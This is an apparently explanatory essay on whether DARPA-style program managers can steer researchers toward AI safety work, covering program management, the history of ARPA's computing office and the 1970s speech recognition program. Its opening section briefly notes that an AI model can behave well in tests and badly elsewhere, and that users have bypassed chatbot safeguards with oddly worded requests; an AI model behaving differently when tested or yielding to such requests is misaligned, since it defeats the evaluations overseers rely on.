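# Whether mission-agency program managers can steer research toward AI safety

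## What program managers do and what counts as steering research

A mission agency is a public funder that pays for research to serve a set purpose, such as defence or health, rather than to advance knowledge in general. The best known is the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which the US Department of Defense set up as ARPA in 1958, after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik 1. DARPA has no laboratories of its own. It pays universities, companies and other laboratories, which it calls performers, and leaves most of the decisions to program managers. A program is a set of projects with one goal, one manager, a budget and an end date. The manager designs the program, picks the teams, sets the milestones and can stop the work. *Funding Breakthrough Research* (Azoulay, Fuchs and colleagues, 2018) puts DARPA at roughly 100 managers and $3 billion a year. The US Department of Energy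 copied the arrangement in ARPA-E, and Britain copied it in its Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Both call their managers program directors.

Some people who work on AI safety, the effort to keep AI systems from doing serious harm, hope that program managers can move AI researchers toward interpretability, formal verification and adversarial robustness.

Interpretability covers methods for finding out why an AI system produces its outputs, including methods that study its internal workings. Training a large language model adjusts billions of numbers until the outputs look right, without anyone writing down the rules the model follows. Developers therefore judge a model mostly by its behaviour in tests, but it can behave well in tests and badly elsewhere. A dependable way to study its internal workings would give them a second kind of evidence.

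Formal verification is mathematical proof, checked by computer, that a system meets a written specification. Unlike testing, which covers only the inputs somebody thought to try, a proof covers every input the specification allows. This is attractive if AI systems are going to run or write software that people's lives depend on. But the proof is only as good as the specification, and it is not easy to specify formally that an assistant does no harm, as it is to specify that a program never reads memory outside its own.

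Adversarial robustness is the ability of an AI system to keep working correctly when someone tries to make it fail. Image classifiers can mislabel a photograph after changes too small for a person to see, and users have bypassed chatbots' safeguards with oddly worded requests. Safeguards must be robust to be of much use against the people they are meant to stop.

### How a program runs

DARPA hires managers partly for their ideas. Applicants submit a résumé and a preliminary program concept that follows the Heilmeier Catechism, a set of questions named after a 1970s director (what are you trying to do, how do people do it today, who cares). DARPA's *What is a Program Manager?* says the appointment lasts two years and can be extended to four. Terms used to be a little longer. DARPA's *Commitment to Small Businesses*, a page from 2016, gave a range of three to five years and warned that a program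 typically ends when its manager leaves.

The new manager then spends months, often a year or more, reading, visiting laboratories and holding small meetings. Joshua Elliott, a DARPA manager from 2017 to 2023, said in Statecraft's *How to Run Good DARPA Programs* that nine times out of ten, managers end up running a changed version of the idea they pitched at interview, or something else. At ARPA-E, the design stage can take 18 months of a 36-month term, so most directors create only one program.

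Program managers set a goal, preferably a numerical one. A 2010 ARPA-E program on grid electricity storage considered only concepts with a projected cost of $100 per kilowatt-hour, far below costs at the time. Azoulay and colleagues report that this figure became the storage industry's benchmark. A program's numerical target can evidently influence people it doesn't fund.

If the office director and the agency's director approve the plan, the manager gets a budget and publishes a call for proposals, known at DARPA as a broad agency announcement. A former manager, writing in the Computing Research Association's *Serving as a DARPA PM* (2021), called this a "meta-grant proposal" in which the manager writes the vision and researchers write proposals to fill it in. DARPA's procedure (2023) gives proposers at least 45 days to respond. Reviewers judge proposals on technical merit, relevance to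 the agency's mission and realistic cost, and the manager may add other criteria. Managers may talk freely with proposers before the deadline, but they may not replace a proposer's ideas with their own or share a competitor's.

The manager also leads the review. He or she chooses the reviewers, reads every proposal that raises no conflict of interest, and recommends which to fund, using the reviewers' evaluations and "the PM's own independent judgment". The office director normally checks that the recommendations suit the agency's needs and that the review followed the rules. Piore, Colatat and Reynolds wrote in *NSF and DARPA as Models for Research Funding* (2015) that the final decision rests with the manager alone. The written rules give the manager somewhat less power than that, but still leave a lot of discretion.

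Program managers continue to direct the work after making awards. DARPA usually writes contracts with specific performance targets, and often sets them higher than anyone expects to reach because missing them prompts debate about what the technology can do. Funded teams report every few months. Elliott described meetings every six months with as many as 200 people, working-group calls five times a week, and day-long site visits. Managers also adjust funding in response to teams' progress. At ARPA-E, budgets and project lengths grew more often than they shrank, but projects that missed major milestones were far more likely to end early.

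Researchers guard against this power. Several of the MIT professors whom Piore and colleagues interviewed had seen DARPA cut contracts midway, sometimes for budget reasons unrelated to their results. A sudden cut is serious for a professor who is paying doctoral students from the contract, so these professors spread their funding across several agencies. As a result, no single manager has much influence over what their groups do.

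The last stage is transition, when results pass to a user such as a military service or a company. Elliott thought it called for a different sort of person from the one who conceives a program, someone willing to approach a great many offices in the government bureaucracy. ARPA-E, which has no military customer, built a "tech-to-market" team to handle transition. In 2017, a National Academies committee concluded that the agency should rethink the team.

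### The ordinary grant, and where the ARPA model fits

Most public money for American academic science is awarded differently. At the National Science Foundation (NSF), researchers propose their own projects, a panel from their discipline ranks the proposals, and the agency generally funds them from the top down until the money runs out. NSF program managers can fund a proposal out of order with a supervisor's approval, but they mostly look after the health of an existing discipline. NSF asks little of researchers once it has made a grant. MIT professors told Piore and colleagues that NSF panels cared so much about feasibility that researchers had to do much of the work before proposing it. Some applied for money for work already under way and spent it on starting their next project.

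Discretion changes which projects get funded. ARPA-E collects outside reviews but does not select projects by score alone, and about half of the projects it chose between 2009 and 2015 would not have been funded under a strict ranking.

It is harder to say whether the results are better. In Piore and colleagues' data on MIT from 1997 to 2008, 12.9% of DARPA awards led to a patent, compared with 3.0% of NSF awards. But DARPA's awards averaged about $2.1 million and the NSF's about $0.6 million, and DARPA spent slightly more per patent ($7.1 million compared with $6.5 million). Patents are also a poor measure of changes in the direction of research, since a professor can patent a great deal without changing subject.

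Azoulay and colleagues reduce the ARPA model to two elements. One is organisational flexibility: independence from the parent department, few layers of management, hiring outside civil service rules, fixed terms and adaptable contracts. The other is program directors' authority to design programs, select projects and manage them actively. They suspect that these practices work only together, so a funder who lets managers choose projects but not manage them would be disappointed. They say nobody has tested this for research programs.

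They also expect the model to work under three conditions. There has to be a mission with measurable goals. The technology has to be young, at the bottom of what they call an S-curve, where people have put in little effort so far and performance could still climb steeply. The innovation system around it has to be inefficient, meaning that private firms would not do the work or could not bring it to market.

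A program on adversarial robustness can fairly easily set a measurable goal, the share of attacks that succeed. Such a goal is harder to find for interpretability. Azoulay and colleagues doubt that the model suits the US government's BRAIN Initiative, because nobody can practically measure how well scientists understand the human brain. A program to "understand" a neural network raises the same doubt unless its manager finds a narrower target. The condition about private firms is also awkward, because AI companies do some safety research themselves and a manager has to find the part that they would leave undone.

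### How managers influence a field

*Rethinking the Role of the State in Technology Development* (Fuchs, 2010) gives the closest account of what managers do day to day. Fuchs followed four chip technologies that DARPA's microsystems office supported between 1992 and 2008: silicon-germanium, strained silicon, 3D packaging and integrated photonics. She held fifty interviews with DARPA officials, professors and people in industry. She checked and supplemented their accounts with their CVs, patent and publication records, DARPA's archives and her observations of industry meetings.

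She found managers doing five things. They identified directions by asking the military what it needed and bringing leading scientists together to brainstorm. They seeded common themes among researchers who were not working together. They built a community by making the teams they funded present to each other in workshops, which got people to share information they would otherwise have kept inside their own institutions. They lent credibility to a new direction so that others would fund it. Finally, they tried not to become its permanent funder.

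One manager's story about silicon-germanium shows how program managers seed research. Jason Woo, a professor at UCLA, brought him a chart with two data points suggesting the material's electrical properties varied with the share of germanium. The manager said two dots did not make a program. Woo faxed a third the next day and got a small grant. The manager also called a fellow at IBM to ask whether he had seen the same effect, and funded him too, with about $2 million. For a time the manager may have been the only person who knew what all of them were doing. To show how funding lends credibility, Fuchs quotes a program manager who said that DARPA's money, though large, mattered to IBM as "the validation" for spending its own. A professor described a similar effect on the NSF, whose grants tended to follow DARPA's.

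Tony Tether, who became DARPA's director in 2001, moved money from universities to established companies and imposed go/no-go reviews. Fuchs found that program managers still did the same five things after these changes, but directed them at different people.

Fuchs's study is good evidence of how program managers work, but weaker evidence of what effect they have. She selected technologies that DARPA had backed, two of which had already reached mainstream production, and had no comparison set of technologies that it had passed over. Much of the testimony comes from people who gave out the money or received it. In the silicon-germanium case, when the manager called IBM, the company said it was already looking at the same thing. The managers Fuchs studied chose among directions that researchers had begun to explore and expanded some of them, but mostly did not come up with the ideas themselves.

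### Four tests of steering

Steering means changing what researchers work on, compared with what they would have done without the program. It can go a short way or a long way, and four tests separate the distances:

1. Did the performers do the funded work?
2. Did researchers without the program's money follow?
3. Did the work outlast the money?
4. Did industry adopt it?

Passing only the first test has some value, but it means paying for a quantity of research without steering it. The fourth test matters especially in AI because frontier companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which train the most capable general models, hold most of the resources, so a technique that never reaches them protects few people.

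These tests can easily mislead. Suppose an agency spends $20 million over four years on image classifiers that resist tampering, and ten university labs publish 60 papers under the program. Robustness was already becoming popular, and the labs would have written 25 of those papers with other funding. Another 15 continue image-compression research that two of the labs had pursued for years, with "robust" added to the title and one extra experiment at the end. The program determined the subject of only the remaining 20, at a cost of $1 million each, but the manager will report all 60 in the final briefing, at about $333,000 each.

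The 25 papers illustrate the counterfactual problem, which is that nobody can observe what the labs would have done otherwise. Researchers usually address this with a comparison group. In *Do thematic funding instruments lead researchers in new directions?*, Madsen and Nielsen studied 10,475 British grant recipients, matching scientists whose funders set the aims of their grants with scientists who chose their own. *Do mission-oriented grant schemes shape the direction of science?* uses a similar comparison to study targeted calls from the Swedish Foundation for Strategic Research. Applicants moved closer to a call's topic than comparable scientists who had not applied, but the shift did not differ significantly between winners and rejected applicants.

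One reading of the Swedish result is that the funding had no effect, and that people apply to calls on subjects they were already moving toward. Another is that the call itself steered applicants, since writing a proposal can commit a scientist to a topic whether or not the proposal wins. The two readings have opposite implications for a program manager. They also show how the comparison method can mislead. If the invented program inspires outside labs to take up robustness, it easily passes the second test, but an evaluator who uses those labs as the comparison group will conclude that it had no effect.

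Over time, research elsewhere can also make a program's work unnecessary, even when its performers do what they were funded to do. Elliott spent $10 million or $12 million over four years on older language-processing methods for extracting cause-and-effect knowledge. When large language models arrived, he replaced what his teams had built with a fine-tuned model that worked as well or better on the first pass.

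The 15 compression papers are examples of relabelling, in which researchers use the funder's words to describe work they would have done anyway. Gläser and Laudel (2016), in *Governing Science*, a review of research on how policy shapes the content of science, treat this "window dressing" as a normal part of applying for grants. They think targeted money also increases real work on the chosen topic, but they found few studies that could measure the increase.

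Counting keywords can mismeasure steering, because researchers can relabel their work without changing it. NSF grants that mention "climate change" in the title or abstract fell from 889 in 2023 to 148 in 2025, according to a count by the news site Grist that appears in Government Executive's *At the National Science Foundation, 'climate change' is disappearing from proposals* (2026). The drop is partly due to the agency approving fewer such grants and partly due to changes in wording. Use of "extreme weather" rose as "climate change" fell, and the Illinois state climatologist said that proposals plainly about climate change get through if they avoid the phrase. Researchers have also added climate labels for political reasons. A scientist at the Department of Agriculture said that a project on growing plants without soil had carried a climate label only to satisfy the previous administration,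 and lost its funding because of the label.

How much researchers relabel their work seems to depend on how badly they need the money. Gläser and Laudel cite a 1996 comparison of Dutch and Canadian scientists by Leydesdorff and Gauthier. Both countries had set up programs in priority fields, but the Dutch used the money to expand those fields, while the Canadians used it to continue their existing lines of research. Leydesdorff and Gauthier attribute the difference partly to the Dutch groups having enough basic funding to add something new, while the Canadians needed the program's money to keep operating.

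## ARPA's computing office, 1962 to 1975

DARPA owes much of its reputation in computing to the Information Processing Techniques Office (IPTO), which it opened in 1962, when the agency was still called ARPA. It revived the office's name in 2026. IPTO paid for much of the early American work on time-sharing, computer graphics and artificial intelligence, and for the ARPANET, the network from which the Internet grew. At first the office was so small that its director also did the work of a program manager, choosing the subjects, finding the researchers and deciding how much money to give them.

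### From command and control to time-sharing

In March 1961 President Kennedy asked Congress to pay for better command and control, the systems through which commanders receive information and direct their forces. ARPA got the job that June and commissioned a study from the Institute for Defense Analyses, a non-profit organisation that advises the Pentagon. The institute reported in November that people commonly overestimated what computers could then do for a commander. Its report, which did not mention time-sharing, listed several areas for research: programming methods, languages through which people and machines could communicate, processes such as pattern recognition and decision-making, and more dependable hardware.

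Time-sharing lets many people use one computer at once by giving each a short turn, switching so quickly that none of them notices the others. In the early 1960s most computer users relied on batch processing, in which they handed in a program and came back later for the results.

J.C.R. Licklider, the psychologist ARPA director Jack Ruina hired to run the office, was already committed to time-sharing when he arrived in October 1962. In a 1957 manuscript, he had used SAGE, the Air Force's computerised air-defence network, as the model for a system in which scientists would share large, linked computers. His 1960 paper "Man-Computer Symbiosis" called such a system a "thinking center" and described a network of them. He had also helped to start a small time-sharing system at Bolt, Beranek and Newman (BBN), a consulting firm in Massachusetts. Eight of the first nine organisations he funded,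 in 1963, worked on time-sharing.

Licklider had to persuade his superiors that his plans counted as command and control. In a 1988 interview, the Computer History Museum's *Interview of Joseph Carl Robnett (J.C.R.) Licklider* (2016), he said he had argued that nobody could really do command and control with batch processing, and that his plans would cost "small change" beside what the Pentagon was already spending on it. They agreed, and then mostly left him alone. *Ideological and Policy Origins of the Internet, 1957-1969* (Russell, 2001) describes Ruina as busy with missile defence and the detection of nuclear tests, and quotes Licklider calling his attitude "benign neglect". A new project needed approval only from the director of the office and the director of ARPA, without review by a panel of outside scientists.

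The military case for time-sharing was incomplete because command and control depends heavily on displays, and the time-sharing systems of the day could not support intensive use of a display at every terminal. Wesley Clark, who designed computers at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, had opposed time-sharing at MIT in 1960 because he thought it had serious limitations. Licklider's stated reason for preferring it was economic. By a rule of thumb known as Grosch's law, a large computer's power rose with the square of its price, so a machine at twice the price did four times the work. If n users each contribute a sum c to a shared machine, its power is proportional to (nc)², and each user's share is proportional to nc², compared with c² for a machine bought alone. Ten users who pool their money therefore each get ten times the computing they could have bought separately, less what the machine loses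 in switching between them.

That argument was good for a university but weaker for the Defense Department, and Licklider knew it. In a 1962 paper he co-wrote, he had said that cost mattered less in critical military systems such as SAGE, and that computing was getting cheaper anyway. He seems to have sincerely believed that the military needed interactive computing. But he had chosen time-sharing himself as the way to get it, before he took the job, and he first steered ARPA itself toward that choice.

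### The money and where it went

The National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999), a history of federal support for computing, gives IPTO's budget as $9 million in 1962, $15 million in 1965 and $23 million in 1970. Russell puts it at about $12 million in 1963, less than 5% of ARPA's total. These sums were small for the Pentagon but very large for computer science research, on which all federal agencies together had spent less than $10 million in 1960, by the National Research Council's count. By 1970 IPTO was funding most of the Defense Department's basic research in computing and about half of its applied research.

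IPTO's share of all American computing research in the 1960s is harder to state, because detailed NSF figures on federal spending in the field begin only in the 1970s, according to *The Federal Partnership with U.S. Industry in U.S. Computer Research*, and companies such as IBM had large laboratories of their own. The NSF's budget suggests how few other funders a university group had. Its computing office had $12.8 million in 1967, nearly as much as IPTO had two years earlier, but $11.3 million went to institutional support, mainly to improve university computing services for users in all fields. That left about $1.5 million for all its other work, including research on computers themselves. Computer scientists in 1963 mostly could not spread their funding across several agencies, as some MIT professors did a generation later so that no one manager could hurt them much.

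Licklider put the money in a few places. The NSF had to think about spreading its grants around the country, but ARPA could pick the groups it thought best, chiefly at MIT, Carnegie (now Carnegie Mellon) and Stanford, and fund them year after year. ARPA preferred teams to individuals because it assumed that a professor working alone could find support elsewhere.

Project MAC, a laboratory at MIT, was the largest of the early commitments. It received $25 million between 1963 and 1970, or more than $3 million a year, which was roughly a fifth of IPTO's budget in 1965. Its researchers built time-sharing systems, but the money also supported artificial intelligence, computer-aided design and work on programming languages. Licklider had wanted one laboratory that cut across MIT's departments, and he needed someone to run it. Robert Fano, who became its first director, said that on a train journey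 to a conference with Licklider and others, he decided to shift his field far enough to take the job. This is among the most direct cases on record of a manager changing a scientist's subject, and it seems to have taken conversation as well as money.

IPTO also brought its contractors together every year to present and argue about their results, and held separate conferences for their graduate students. Contracts ran for several years, so a student could count on support to the end of a doctorate. Stanford and Carnegie founded computer science departments in 1965, and MIT followed in 1968. US universities awarded 19 doctorates in the subject in 1966, so a few well-funded departments could train much of the next generation.

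The number of computer science and computer engineering departments grew from 6 in 1965 to 56 in 1975. The National Research Council credits this growth to federal research money in general, and IPTO can take only part of the credit. It gave little attention to universities outside the few it funded, while the NSF spent $12.3 million between 1968 and 1970 on training, curricula and computer-assisted teaching. Because IPTO concentrated its funding, its graduates often could not find money to continue the same research at other universities, so many took their methods into industry and non-defence uses. This probably spread the ideas faster, though the academic research stayed at the universities IPTO funded.

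### Engelbart's lost year

Douglas Engelbart, an engineer at the Stanford Research Institute in Menlo Park, California, was already interested in interactive computing before Licklider took over IPTO. Since the 1950s he had wanted to build consoles at which people could use a computer to write, draw and solve problems together. A small Air Force grant and some of the institute's own money supported his work, but most funders turned him down. In a memoir that circulates as *Doug Engelbart Introduction by Charles Irby*, after the colleague who introduced it, he recalled one agency telling him that Palo Alto was too far from the centres of computer expertise for him to find good programmers. When Licklider arrived at IPTO, Engelbart was "figuratively standing at the door" with a proposal.

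Engelbart had funding by early 1963, but it came with a change of plan. He had proposed to buy a local computer and build an interactive workstation around it. Licklider asked him instead to connect a display to the Q-32, a large military computer some 300 miles away at the System Development Corporation in Santa Monica, and to run his experiments through its time-sharing system. The corporation was still building that system under its own IPTO contract.

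Later in the year the plan grew to include a data link between the two cities, with a small computer in Menlo Park to manage the connection. Engelbart called the first year "very unproductive" for his project's purposes. He blamed "various reasons" that he thought were common in pioneering work, so the redirection may not have been the only cause. His group did use the remote machine to build an experimental system, with Air Force money, for managing information while programmers wrote their programs. Still, he spent the year fitting his research to another contractor's unfinished product because the product mattered to his funder.

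Licklider then agreed to support something close to the original plan, but could not offer enough for both a research staff and a computer. The small machine in Menlo Park, which held about 8,000 words of memory, had cost well over $100,000. Engelbart credits his project's survival to an unexpected offer from Robert Taylor, a psychologist then at NASA, who had been looking for a way to fund him. With money from both agencies, the group built NLS, which included a mouse and windows. Engelbart demonstrated it at a San Francisco conference in 1968. Xerox's researchers took up these ideas in the 1970s, and Apple and Microsoft later sold them to the general public.

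Licklider had the power to change what Engelbart worked on and used it for about a year, but the change did not last. The work that industry eventually adopted came from the agenda Engelbart had brought with him. IPTO helped pay for that agenda for more than a decade, but a second funder had to rescue it after the first had diverted him from it.

### Making the universities join a network

Engelbart wanted ARPA's money for roughly the purpose ARPA had in mind. The ARPANET is a harder test of a manager's influence because many who had to take part did not want it.

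In 1963, Licklider wrote half-jokingly to his contractors about an "Intergalactic Computer Network", when they were still struggling to make single time-sharing systems work. In 1964 he chose Ivan Sutherland, a 26-year-old computer graphics specialist, to succeed him, and Sutherland put more of the budget into graphics. Taylor, who came from NASA and became the office's director in 1966, was the first to make a network a serious project. In an interview published by the Computer History Museum (2017), he recalled convincing ARPA's director, Charles Herzfeld, in about 15 minutes, and said Herzfeld took the money, probably around $1 million, from another ARPA project.

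Taylor wanted Lawrence Roberts of Lincoln Laboratory to run it, but Roberts declined because he was more interested in graphics. Taylor noticed that the laboratory got 51% of its funds from the Defense Department, and asked Herzfeld to telephone the laboratory's director and explain that sending Roberts to Washington would be in everyone's interest. Roberts was working at the Pentagon by January 1967. According to Russell, Taylor later called this "blackmail", though Roberts also recalled that by then he wanted to get his field's research out into the world.

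Roberts planned to connect all the computers that ARPA sponsored, so that researchers at one site could use the machines and programs at another and IPTO could stop buying duplicate equipment. *ARPANET, Part 1* (2019) concludes that the network had no real military justification. The researchers who led IPTO's projects disliked the plan when they heard it. Their own computers would have had to run the network under the first design, and ibiblio's *Internet Pioneers* says that they did not want to give up scarce computing power and could not see what they would gain.

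Some of IPTO's most favoured contractors opposed the network. In the Charles Babbage Institute's *An Interview with Lawrence G. Roberts* (1989), from which Russell quotes, Roberts named Marvin Minsky of MIT and John McCarthy of Stanford, two founders of artificial intelligence, and remembered them "fighting all along the way". They saw a stranger using their computer as an invasion of privacy. Licklider, who had returned to MIT and was directing Project MAC, also met resistance from his staff. He liked the network and told them to expect it to take at least a tenth of their effort, but most of them cared more about their own research.

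Roberts responded by telling the universities that IPTO would not buy them new computers until they had used up the resources already available on the network. He also made joining easier by adopting Clark's suggestion to put a separate small computer at each site to handle the network's traffic, so that the main machine lost little capacity and the researchers had less software to write. Clark, who had opposed time-sharing, had no interest in sharing computers himself. *ARPANET, Part 3* (2019) notes that he kept his own campus, Washington University in St. Louis, off the network for years.

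The network had 4 sites in 1970 and 23 a year later. The software that let the sites' computers exchange anything useful was not finished until late 1971. James Pelkey, who interviewed Licklider, suspected the sites would not commit enough effort. Licklider was less sure. He thought everybody was enjoying the interesting parts of a very hard job, and that only "Larry's firm resolve and a little control over the budget" got them to do the parts Roberts needed done.

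Minsky and McCarthy came to like the network once they could copy each other's papers over it. Much of its value turned out to come from email, which Licklider could not remember anyone at ARPA setting up as a project.

Evaluators usually have to guess what researchers would have done otherwise, as with the Swedish applicants. But IPTO's contractors had said they would prefer to keep their computers to themselves, and they connected them because Roberts controlled whether they got their next machine. This account comes mostly from interviews two decades later with the men who won the argument. Minsky and McCarthy also continued to work on artificial intelligence after connecting their computers. Roberts used his control over equipment to get scientists to cooperate with a shared facility, which is a smaller request than asking them to change subjects.

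### What the office started and what it enlarged

Time-sharing was under way before IPTO existed. McCarthy proposed it at MIT in a 1959 memo, and by 1961 MIT's computer centre was running the Compatible Time-Sharing System on an IBM machine. The National Research Council says the NSF paid for the system's design, while Licklider remembered the money coming from the Office of Naval Research; in both accounts the money came from outside ARPA. BBN had a smaller system that let two people, and later five, share one computer. Project MAC began in 1963 by adopting the MIT system and extending it, at first to 24 terminals around the campus and eventually to 160, of which 30 could run at once.

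By 1965, most computer manufacturers had announced time-sharing systems of their own, and the products that sold were often simpler than the ones IPTO supported. Project MAC's ambitious Multics system, started in 1965 with General Electric and Bell Laboratories, ran late and was not complete until 1969. Licklider also saw a simpler system sell better at IBM, where he worked after leaving ARPA. He recalled that the company's large official system sold perhaps two copies, while a rival about a tenth of its size, from an IBM group in Cambridge, sold 50 or 100.

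IPTO seems to have made some difference to the companies. IBM had refused to modify its machines for MIT, so MIT turned to General Electric. The National Research Council credits Project MAC's early results with convincing IBM and other manufacturers that they had to pursue time-sharing. By 1967 some 20 firms were competing to sell time-shared computing, a business worth about $20 million a year, and by the mid-1970s nearly every mainframe on sale offered time-sharing. Kenneth Thompson and Dennis Ritchie, two Bell Laboratories researchers who had worked on Multics and grown tired of its complexity, wrote a much simpler operating system called Unix, which long outlived Multics.

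Time-sharing would probably have arrived without IPTO, but later, on a smaller scale, and with fewer people trained to use it. No one knows how much later, because there is no comparable country or field without an IPTO to check against. The office also favoured time-sharing over Clark's small interactive computers, each meant for a single user. Both approaches freed people from the batch queue, and personal computers eventually won. Licklider said in 1988 that sharing the processor had never been fundamentally important to him. Processors were expensive in the 1960s, but he really wanted people to share memory and the information in it.

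The office has a stronger claim to have started Project MAC as an institution and the ARPANET as a working network. Licklider said the idea of a laboratory joining MIT's departments came from ARPA. Paul Baran had already worked out the network's central technique, which breaks messages into small blocks and routes each one separately, in eleven volumes at the RAND Corporation, an Air Force think tank. By Licklider's account, Taylor and Roberts were well into their project before they learned of Baran's work. But the telephone company, which could have built such a network, showed no interest, and the universities had to be pushed. The chip managers whom Fuchs studied also built on other people's ideas.

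IPTO always had less influence over companies than over universities. Licklider found IBM much harder to influence, even from inside the company. He offered companies small contracts simply to get their researchers talking to his. Xerox accepted one, for no more than $25,000 a year, and became part of his circle, but Bell Laboratories did not want one.

### The turn to military relevance

IPTO's directors could follow their own interests because almost nobody above them asked what the research was for. Allan Blue, who administered the office's contracts, recalled that there was "no concern with relevance". In 1969, as the Vietnam War squeezed research budgets and students protested against military work on campus, Congress passed the Mansfield Amendment to the 1970 defence authorisation act, which barred the military from funding research without a "direct or apparent relationship to a specific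 military function".

Some program managers expected to satisfy Congress by rewriting their project descriptions, and the National Research Council thinks they were often right. The researchers whose work they relabelled carried on as before. The amendment lasted only a short time, but the mood behind it lasted longer and led the Pentagon to expect useful results from research sooner. IPTO had at first classed all its computing research as basic, but by the early 1970s more than half of its budget was in the next category, exploratory development, and most of the growth after 1971 came there. Some of the basic research moved to the NSF. In 1975, Defense Department funding for mathematics and computer science fell to its lowest level in two decades.

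Licklider returned to run IPTO in January 1974 and found the job much changed. Stephen Lukasik, the director of ARPA, by then renamed DARPA, would not consider a proposal without milestones. Telepolis' *Creating the Needed Interface* recounts that Stanford submitted a proposal whose ideas Licklider thought excellent, but Stanford had to restructure it completely to include milestones. Les Earnest, commenting on the episode years later, said that "there's no way to schedule discoveries".

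George Heilmeier, of the Heilmeier Catechism, replaced Lukasik in January 1975 and pressed harder. He was a device physicist from industry, known for his work on liquid-crystal displays, and he wanted the same kind of clear account from artificial intelligence researchers of what they were trying to do and what the Defense Department would get from it. In April 1975 Licklider sent his contractors a worried message that the agency was increasingly devaluing basic research in favour of quick solutions to military problems. Heilmeier later ended IPTO's speech understanding program, although it had met its milestones. Licklider later thought he should have been more patient in explaining the field to Heilmeier, and noted that Heilmeier went on to promote artificial intelligence at Texas Instruments.

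Researchers and historians disagree about how much harm this did. Telepolis sides with Licklider and describes the change as breaking a pipeline of new ideas. Engelbart had a similar experience. From 1974 his sponsors increasingly paid him to pursue other organisations' targets, and by his account his own line of research virtually stopped. The National Research Council judges the change less harshly, describing an office that had already won legitimacy for its field and had ten years of ideas to try out on a larger scale. Robert Kahn, who joined as a program manager in 1972, worked with Vinton Cerf in these years on the protocols that still connect the Internet, so the stricter regime did not stop important work.

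Time-sharing, the graphics work and the ARPANET all date from before milestones became a rule at IPTO. Directors then chose a subject and a few groups and managed them with what the National Research Council calls a "light touch". Roberts forced people to use the network as a common facility, but he left them to run their own research. IPTO's early record therefore offers little support for the numerical targets and early terminations that DARPA and ARPA-E use now. It is better evidence for giving a knowledgeable manager money, several years and few people to answer to.

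It also depended on continuity that later programs seldom had. A DARPA program now typically ends when its manager leaves, but for a decade each head of IPTO had a say in choosing the next, and the priorities carried over with some changes of emphasis. In 1975 Heilmeier chose Licklider's successor himself, picking a colonel he thought he could work with.

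## Speech recognition and the use of shared tests

DARPA has made two large efforts to get computers to recognise speech. The first, the Speech Understanding Research program, ran from 1971 to 1976, set numerical targets, and ended in an argument over whether anyone had met them. The second, which began in the mid-1980s, relied on shared tests, in which every team works from the same recordings and one outside body scores the results. Researchers in many other parts of AI now use shared tests too.

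### The targets of 1971

Lawrence Roberts, who had made the universities join the ARPANET, started the speech program against expert advice. In a 1969 letter to a scientific journal, John Pierce of Bell Laboratories had compared speech recognition researchers to mad inventors. The National Research Council notes that a National Academy of Sciences committee under Pierce also advised against the program.

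Roberts wanted a system that could handle 10,000 words, spoken by many people over the telephone, by 1973. According to Nilsson's (2010) history of artificial intelligence, a study group under Allen Newell of Carnegie Mellon reduced the target to 1,000 words spoken into a good microphone and moved the deadline to 1976. The system could require an artificial grammar and a narrow subject, but it had to misinterpret fewer than 10% of sentences. The group gave this "a moderate chance of success". Roberts committed about $3 million a year for five years, and the main contracts went to Carnegie Mellon, BBN, Lincoln Laboratory, the System Development Corporation (SDC) and the Stanford Research Institute (SRI).

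The program's name reflected a belief that a computer would have to understand a sentence to recognize its words correctly. William Woods of BBN presented evidence for this at a meeting recorded in Science Applications, Inc.'s *Minutes of the Speech Understanding Workshop* (1975). People labeling the sounds in a spectrogram, a picture of a recording's frequencies over time, got about a quarter wrong. When they could also look up which words fitted and judge which combinations made sense, they identified 96% of the words. The teams therefore wrote rules by hand for pronunciation, grammar and the subject under discussion, and built programs to combine them.

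The targets only partly determined what the teams worked on. Erman, Hayes-Roth and colleagues, who built one of the Carnegie Mellon entries, write in *The Hearsay-II Speech-Understanding System* that the common goals strongly pointed the groups in the same direction, but each group still emphasised what it already knew. BBN concentrated on language and phonetics, SRI on meaning and dialogue, and Carnegie Mellon on how to organise a large program.

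### Harpy's score and the argument about it

Four systems had scores by the time the program ended in September 1976. SDC and SRI had planned a joint system, but SDC had trouble getting computer time, and only SDC's own version has a score. The figures below come from Erman and colleagues. The branching factor is the average number of words a system's grammar allows at each point in a sentence, so a higher number means a harder task.

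| System | Builder | Test sentences | Speakers | Branching factor | Sentences misinterpreted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harpy | Carnegie Mellon | 184 | 5 | 33 | 5% |
| Hearsay-II | Carnegie Mellon | 22 | 1 | 33 and 46 | 9% and 26% |
| SDC | SDC | 54 | 1 | 105 | 76% |
| HWIM | BBN | 124 | 3 | 196 | 56% |

Bruce Lowerre, a doctoral student, built Harpy. Before anyone spoke, the program combined the grammar, the pronunciations and the rules for how neighbouring words run together into one network of 15,000 nodes, which contained every sentence the system could accept. Harpy then compared a recording with the network from left to right, dropping any path that scored much worse than the best one so far. It needed about 28 million computer instructions for each second of speech, well under the target of roughly 300 million, but a typical laboratory machine of the time still took over a minute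 to run them.

The method worked because the targets allowed a small language. Harpy answered questions about a collection of artificial intelligence papers, such as which ones a given author had written, and could accept only sentences in its network. Erman and colleagues, whose own system lost to it, thought Harpy was excellent for a simple and highly constrained language but expected more complex kinds of knowledge to be difficult to add. Lowerre had met DARPA's specification but made little progress on the problem it was meant to represent.

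Nobody had worked out the full details of the testing when the program began. As a result, the table's error rates for HWIM and Harpy are not comparable, because HWIM had to choose among about six times as many words at each point. Nilsson adds that HWIM's builders had already used 31 of its test sentences while designing it. Dennis Klatt of MIT, who reviewed the program, concluded that only Harpy had met the goals, but he could not tell whether the three systems from Carnegie Mellon and BBN differed much in ability. Other researchers, and some of DARPA's own managers, thought that none of the three had.

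Roberts had planned another five years of work after the program, but DARPA refused the money. Licklider later said the project had met its main objectives but "that wasn't enough to save it", because it had produced no conspicuously good device to show people. The budget was also short before anyone had a final score. In November 1975 Major Carlstrom, the ARPA officer who called Woods's meeting, told contractors and other government agencies that funding was at "a very strained point" and that ARPA would probably struggle to maintain it. With Heilmeier now running the agency and pressing for military results, a cleaner test might not have rescued the program, but it would at least have made it harder to justify the refusal by saying the research had failed.

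### How a shared test works

DARPA resumed large-scale funding of speech recognition in 1984, as part of a broader computing program. Charles Wayne, the program manager most closely associated with the return, built the speech work around evaluation. Church and Hestness (2019), in *A survey of 25 years of evaluation*, argue that no other kind of program could have won funding at the time, at least in America. According to the National Research Council, the quarrel over the 1976 tests led DARPA's managers and the researchers they funded to agree in advance on how to measure success. The National Bureau of Standards, which became the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in 1988, helped run the tests.

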